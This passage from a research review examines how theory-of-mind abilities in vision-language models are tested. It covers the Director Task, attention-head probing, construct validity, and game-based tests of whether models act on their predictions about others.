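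The Director Task is a real example from theory of mind, because removing the partition changes which block is right. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* reports that GPT-5.5 got none of the twelve scenes right with the partition and all twelve right without it. Its average would be 50%, but it never got both versions of a scene right. Claude Opus 4.7 would average 54%, with both versions right for one of the twelve scenes. Gemini 3.0 Pro got both versions right for every scene.

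A follow-up question in words can't replace a second picture. *MovieGraph-ToM* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives models part of a film's script and, for some questions, up to five stills. After a model has answered a series of questions, the researchers ask about the answers it didn't choose, using prompts that begin with a premise such as "Assuming the previous answer was X". The ten models scored between 0.83 and 0.92 out of 1 on these questions.

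The prompt supplies the new premise but the stills stay the same, so the test measures whether a model can reason from an assumption, not whether it would notice a change in the picture. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that can't process pictures, scored 0.88, slightly higher than the multimodal GPT-4o-mini.

### Replacing people with shapes

Tests that use coloured blocks or moving triangles remove cues from faces, clothing, gender and familiar settings, but other shortcuts can remain. In the Director Task, a model might learn that the correct block is usually the red one or the one on the left, so the researchers varied the colours, the labels, the position of the correct block and whether the director asked for the largest or the smallest.

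In one control, the director was on the model's side of the table, where the partition hid nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly said what the director could see in only seven of the twelve scenes, compared with all twelve when there was no partition. It may still have been using a shortcut, treating the partition as a sign that something was hidden regardless of where the director was.

A single frame of the triangles also contains cues. With one still instead of 16, the average intention score for the randomly drifting triangles rose from 0.98 to 1.48 out of 5. Shapes can evidently suggest a story without movement. Replacing people with shapes prevents a model from relying on a smile or a uniform, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has used the movement.

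### Probing the model's internal signals

All these controls change a model's input and measure its output, whereas internal probes examine the signals in between. *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the components of a model that combine information from different parts of its input. The tests used frames from first-person videos, with questions about the goal, belief and next action of the person whose viewpoint was shown.

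The researchers first made tiny changes to the frames, calculated to push the model towards a wrong answer. For each attention head, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the head's activity whether the model had received the original or the altered frames. They then kept the frames the same and trained other probes to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Many heads throughout the model responded to the changes, but the heads that best distinguished right answers were mostly in the middle layers.

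A probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore calculated corrections to move the activity away from the patterns for altered frames and wrong answers, and added them to the most sensitive heads. They used 30% of the questions to calculate the corrections and the rest to test them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for LLaVA-Next-Video-7B.

| | Goal | Belief | Next action |
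|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.5 | 38.9 | 24.0 |
| Visual correction only | 73.2 | 39.2 | 25.3 |
| Reasoning correction only | 72.6 | 45.3 | 29.0 |
| Both corrections | 74.5 | 45.3 | 29.7 |
| Both corrections reversed | 50.6 | 20.6 | 10.1 |
| Random change | 62.1 | 39.2 | 25.4 |

The corrections raised scores, reversing them lowered scores, and a random change made little difference, which is good evidence that the signals affect the model's answers. The visual correction helped a lot with goals but did no better than a random change on beliefs. A weak visual signal was therefore probably not the main obstacle for beliefs.

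The reasoning correction could reflect how correct answers in this test are worded. To check whether it worked on another test, Liu and colleagues applied corrections from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to MMToM-QA without further training. With only video as input, the model's score on belief questions rose from 47.0% to 64.3%. This is encouraging, but the original score was below the 50% chance rate, so the correction may have removed a bias toward wrong answers instead of improving the model's reasoning about beliefs.

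These probes don't show whether a model used the right part of the picture. The altered frames disrupted its processing of the whole scene, so the visual correction doesn't separate a person's gaze from the setting. A better comparison would use pairs such as the two exam pictures, where only the student's gaze changes. Researchers could find the signals that differ between the two, alter them, and see whether the answer changes from copying to working. GridToM by Li and colleagues already provides such pairs for simple animated scenes, using open and closed doors.

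## Whether the scores measure theory of mind

Suppose a model fails a test without the pictures. When given the pictures, it changes its answer only if the relevant evidence changes, such as where a student in an exam is looking. The model is evidently using the right part of the picture, but researchers can still disagree about whether its score measures theory of mind.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a model's capability as a construct, something researchers can't measure directly and have to infer from scores. A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. The usual evidence for this is that its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, agree less with scores on tests of different abilities, and predict how the test-taker behaves outside the test.

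### Agreement with other tests

The first two kinds of evidence come from comparing how different tests rank the same models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 benchmarks, using a method adapted from the psychologists Campbell and Fiske. Two benchmarks for the same ability should rank models more similarly than two benchmarks for different abilities. The original method also checks for agreement caused by a shared format. For example, a test of emotions in photographs and a test of reading charts might rank models similarly because both require interpreting an image and choosing a letter.

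Agreement between tests can also be misleading because better models tend to do better at everything. Suppose models' scores on a photograph test of emotion and a picture-story test of belief have a correlation of 0.7, and each test has a correlation of 0.85 with general ability. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of general ability is:

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}} = \frac{0.7 - 0.7225}{0.2775} \approx -0.08$$

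Here $x$ and $y$ are the two tests and $g$ is general ability. General ability explains all of the seemingly strong agreement between the tests. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses a similar check for text, testing whether a model's theory-of-mind score is a better predictor of how well it understands indirect language than its general language ability is.

There is little evidence of this kind for image tests. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* found a correlation of −0.19 between nine models' rankings on the Director Task and their rankings on the moving triangles. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. Even with 50 models, the margin of error would be nearly 0.3 either way, and models from the same company are too similar to count as fully independent.

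The Director Task measure is also poorly suited to this purpose. It is the gap in accuracy between reporting the director's view and moving the right block. Gemini 3.0 Pro got everything right, so its gap was zero, which is closer to the gap for autistic adults in earlier research (34 percentage points) than to the gap for typical adults (about 44). The study calls this an artifact.

No model was closest to typical adults on both tasks. This doesn't show that the models lack theory of mind, because a person can also resemble typical adults in some of the abilities that make it up and differ from them in others. For example, autistic and typical adults give different descriptions of triangles that tease or deceive each other, but similar descriptions of triangles that simply chase each other.

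Researchers can decide in advance which scores should agree. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for this approach. A nomological network is a theory of how abilities relate to one another and to test scores. Such a theory might predict that scores for judging what someone can see correlate strongly with scores for judging what they know, but only weakly with scores for naming facial expressions. A low correlation would then count against a test only where the theory predicted a high one.

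### Reliable answers, whatever produces them

Some people hold that it doesn't matter how a model reaches its answers, so long as they are reliable. Someone who uses a model to notice when a colleague is upset, for example, may not care how it does so. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) make a good case for this view in *Position*, although their main argument is a different one. They point out that a model could predict someone perfectly from a cue that always accompanies what the person is thinking. They also argue that an ability should be defined by the problem it solves, not by the method, unless some behaviour is possible only with that method.

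The best reply is that a test can't show that a cue always works. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen items, its true error rate is probably below 1%, but only for situations like those in the test. Sahin and colleagues cite other researchers' work with text stories designed to be difficult for models. Accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B, though models can solve the classic versions of such tasks.

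A defender of this view can answer that those models were merely unreliable, and that people sometimes fail altered versions of these tests too. This is fair, but it means a good score on one fixed set of pictures is never enough. The test would need varied scenes, including some where the usual cues are misleading.

### Representing another person's mental state

Other researchers hold that a test should show that the model represents what another person thinks or feels. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) argues that unclear definitions of theory of mind are a major reason researchers disagree about whether models have it.

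The best argument for this view is that knowing how a model reaches its answers helps predict where it will fail. A model that represents what a boy has seen should still answer correctly when the room and object are new, while one that has learned a pattern of false-belief stories may not. In a related argument, Cuzzolin writes that a machine needs theory of mind to explain people's behaviour as well as predict it, and that this could help with rare situations.

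One reply is that people judge each other's understanding by what they say and do, without examining their brains. It is also unclear what kind of internal signal would be enough to show theory of mind.

The study by Sahin and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide whether the scores measure theory of mind. Besides false beliefs and out-of-date photographs, it included a programming task in Python that involves no people. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list. The copy keeps its old contents when the original changes, so it can go out of date much as a belief can. By contrast, `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so any change to the list shows up under both names.

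In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same components detected the mismatch in all three tasks, and their effects on the answers correlated at 0.76 to 0.90 between tasks. The researchers then added the internal signal for an out-of-date photograph while the model answered questions about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other answer by 23.2 on its internal scale, slightly more than the signal for a false belief did (20.9). The signal from the Python task pushed it by 15.6. Transfer was weaker in some other directions. For example, on questions about photographs, the Python signal had only 23% of the effect of the photograph signal.

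This is good evidence that the model used a general mechanism on these questions, though it may also have one specific to beliefs. The study used only three story templates and two models. In people, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, which many researchers take as a sign of a specialised mechanism. A general mechanism can still represent a belief, but whether that counts as theory of mind depends on whether the definition requires a specialised one.

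If vision-language models use the same mechanism, a correct answer about a false belief in a picture would not be evidence of a special ability to reason about minds. Some wrong answers might also come from misreading the picture. The study's stories include the fact that Alice has driven away and can't see the food truck, but a model given a picture has to infer that a boy facing the window can't see his sister moving the cookies. It could detect mismatches well and still fail because it misjudged where the boy was looking.

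The finding is much less relevant to most other image tests, because recognising that a woman is embarrassed, or that two people are married, doesn't require comparing an out-of-date belief with the facts.

### Adapting to a partner

Riemer and colleagues argue that benchmarks should measure whether a model adapts to a partner. They call predicting what others will do "literal theory of mind" and responding well to that behavior "functional theory of mind". Their best argument is that models don't always act on their predictions. People normally do, so a test of prediction is some evidence of how a person will behave.

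They demonstrate it with 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure regret, the number of points a player falls short of the best possible play:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t^{*}$ is the reward for the best play in round $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward the player got. Against an opponent that always plays rock, playing paper every time earns 100 points, while playing at random earns about zero. Random play therefore has a regret of about 1 point per round. The last column of the table shows the regret the player would have had if it had always acted on its own prediction.

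| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent's move almost every time but played barely better than random. DeepSeek's model, which reasons before it answers, played very well despite much worse predictions. But it did badly against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's, with a regret of 0.91 per round, compared with 0.22 for the simple program.

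One reply is that prediction is enough when a person makes the decisions and the model only advises. Riemer and colleagues accept this for some uses, but point out that people often also want a recommendation.

A stronger reply is that a model can fail to adapt for reasons unrelated to understanding others. When the researchers told Llama-3-70B what the opponent was about to play, its regret fell from 0.44 to 0.24, still well above the simple program's 0.08. The model no longer had to infer the opponent's move, so the remaining errors came from choosing a poor response. Success may not show understanding either, because the simple program did well by learning from past moves. A test of adaptation therefore also needs evidence of construct validity.

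Newer models do better at such games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a text version of rock, paper, scissors with algorithms of three levels of sophistication as opponents. GPT-5 adapted to each level and outperformed the human participants. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so Riemer and colleagues' results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

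Sohail and colleagues also used a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. They had some models predict the employer's choice before making their own. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek's payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1, with predictions no better than chance. Since the predictions weren't accurate, the prompt evidently helped in some other way. This supports Riemer and colleagues' point that a model's actions don't always match its predictions. A higher payoff therefore isn't proof that a model understands its opponent better.

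### From beliefs to actions in shared spaces

The test itself can also cause a gap between what a model reports and what it does. In the Director Task study by Guo and colleagues, asking what the director could see made several models more likely to choose the wrong block. Asking for the number of blocks instead changed the rate of wrong choices by at most 5.4 percentage points for the five GPT models given both questions, and lowered it by 15.3 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Tests that score an action after a question about beliefs should therefore include a version without that question.

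*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by asking about beliefs only after the task is over. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated household, where agents have different private information and can exchange only a limited number of messages. In a simple case, one agent puts a bowl on a table and another has to confirm that it is there. If the second agent can't see the table, the first has to realise this and tell it that the bowl is there. To rule out tasks that were hard for other reasons, the researchers kept only those that agents could complete when they all had the same information.

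The table shows the average percentage of successful runs for four of the seven models.

| | Standard tasks, action | Standard tasks, belief questions | Hard tasks, action | Hard tasks, belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the hard tasks, all four models were much better at reporting beliefs than at acting on them. Juneja and colleagues emphasise that none of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts, while the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the task figure requires three successes and the belief figure is an average, but the gap remains large when both are averages.

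On the standard tasks, however, both Gemini models acted successfully more often than they reported beliefs correctly, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The researchers' program wrote the hard tasks from examples that leading models had mostly failed, so the low scores for action are partly a result of the test's design. The results therefore show that a model's success at reporting beliefs can differ from its success at acting, but not that models are generally better at reporting.

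*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) studied vision-language models in a treasure hunt. Two characters stand in a virtual room with two boxes. The guide knows which box holds the treasure, and the seeker has to find out. Over ten rounds, both can move, turn and show facial expressions, and they speak in rounds three, six and nine. At the end, the box closer to the seeker opens.

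The guide either helps the seeker or competes with it. The prompt also sets whether the guide should take the seeker's beliefs into account. The table shows the expected results and how often they occurred with PCM-LLM, the researchers' system, which has a module for reasoning about beliefs.

| The guide's role | Considers the seeker's beliefs? | Expected result | PCM-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | No | Seeker finds the treasure | 90% |
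| Helps | Yes | Seeker finds the treasure | 84% |
| Competes | No | Seeker finds it, because the guide goes to the right box | 92% |
| Competes | Yes | Guide misleads the seeker into choosing the empty box | 70% |

The paper gives the number of models as 13 in some places and 16 in others. It lists 11 vision-language models, one text-only model, PCM-LLM, and two versions with extra training. Each played 50 games in each condition. None of the 11 vision-language models did significantly better than 50% in any condition. The researchers treat 50% as chance, but a game also counts as a failure if the seeker doesn't end up closer to either box. LLaVA-7B scored zero in every condition, mainly because its characters hardly moved.

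Yan and colleagues identify two bottlenecks: most models, when playing the guide, didn't move or look consistently towards either box, and even when the guide gave clear signals, the seeker didn't follow them. InternVL3.5-14B's guide, for example, clearly indicated the right box when it was helping, but the seeker's choices were almost unrelated to the guide's signals. In one game played by Qwen3-VL-8B, the guide told the seeker which box held the treasure. The seeker acknowledged this but stepped towards the other box.

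The researchers also replaced the images with blank ones for two models with about eight billion parameters each. This made no consistent difference to how often either model's games ended as expected. InternVL3.5-8B even gave clearer signals without the images. In one helping condition, its score for moving towards the right box rose from 0.04 to 0.56, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the seeker's success rate rose only from 49% to 54%.

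Yan and colleagues conclude that the models don't make meaningful use of visual social signals, and that images may distract InternVL. But the prompts also gave the characters' positions, the directions they faced and their facial expressions as text. Replacing an image with a blank one therefore removed little that a model needed, and the result doesn't show whether the models could use the images if they were the only source of this information.

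The broader results also cover only small, openly available models, and there is no human score for comparison. The guide's only instruction in the action prompt was to match its strategy to its "theory of mind order", so some models may not have understood what to do. PCM-LLM shows that the game can be won, but not that a model needs a built-in module to win it.

None of these studies shows whether scores on still-image tests predict how models treat people. To find out, researchers could give the same models a still-image test and a task such as the treasure hunt, with the relevant information shown only in images. If the test is valid for this purpose, its scores should predict success in the task better than general ability does.

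### Why a test that works for people may not work for models

Many image tests borrow their tasks from psychology. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (2025) argues that problems in the original human tests persist, and get worse, when researchers use them on models. Researchers dispute whether the Eyes Test, for instance, is valid even for people. A test that is valid for people could still be invalid for models.

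One reason to doubt that the scores measure theory of mind is that a model may have seen the test in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem, called data leakage, as one of several criticisms of these tests. Most people taking a psychological test haven't studied its answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 12 of 36 items and can work out 60% of the other 24. On average it would get 12 + 14.4 = 26.4 right, or 73%. A person with the same score would have worked out or guessed nearly all of those answers.

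New pictures can reveal this kind of memorisation, as with the multiracial version of the Eyes Test. They are less helpful if a model has learned the usual plot rather than particular items. Sahin and colleagues note that false-belief stories are common in training data. A model could learn from them that a character who is out of the room when an object is moved will look for it in its old place, and apply this to new characters, rooms and objects. Stories in which the character learns about the move can reveal this, as they did with GPT-4o in GridToM.

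People and models can also make the same mistake for different reasons. Adults taking the Director Task sometimes reach for an object hidden from the director, even though the researchers have made clear that it isn't part of the game. They make fewer mistakes when a simple rule excludes the same objects, so they seem to have difficulty using another person's perspective.

By contrast, the GPT models that Guo and colleagues tested almost stopped making the error once the prompt spelled out what the director knew and meant. Many of their earlier mistakes therefore probably came from how they interpreted the request, not from difficulty in setting aside their own view. A model and a seven-year-old could get the same score on this task for different reasons.
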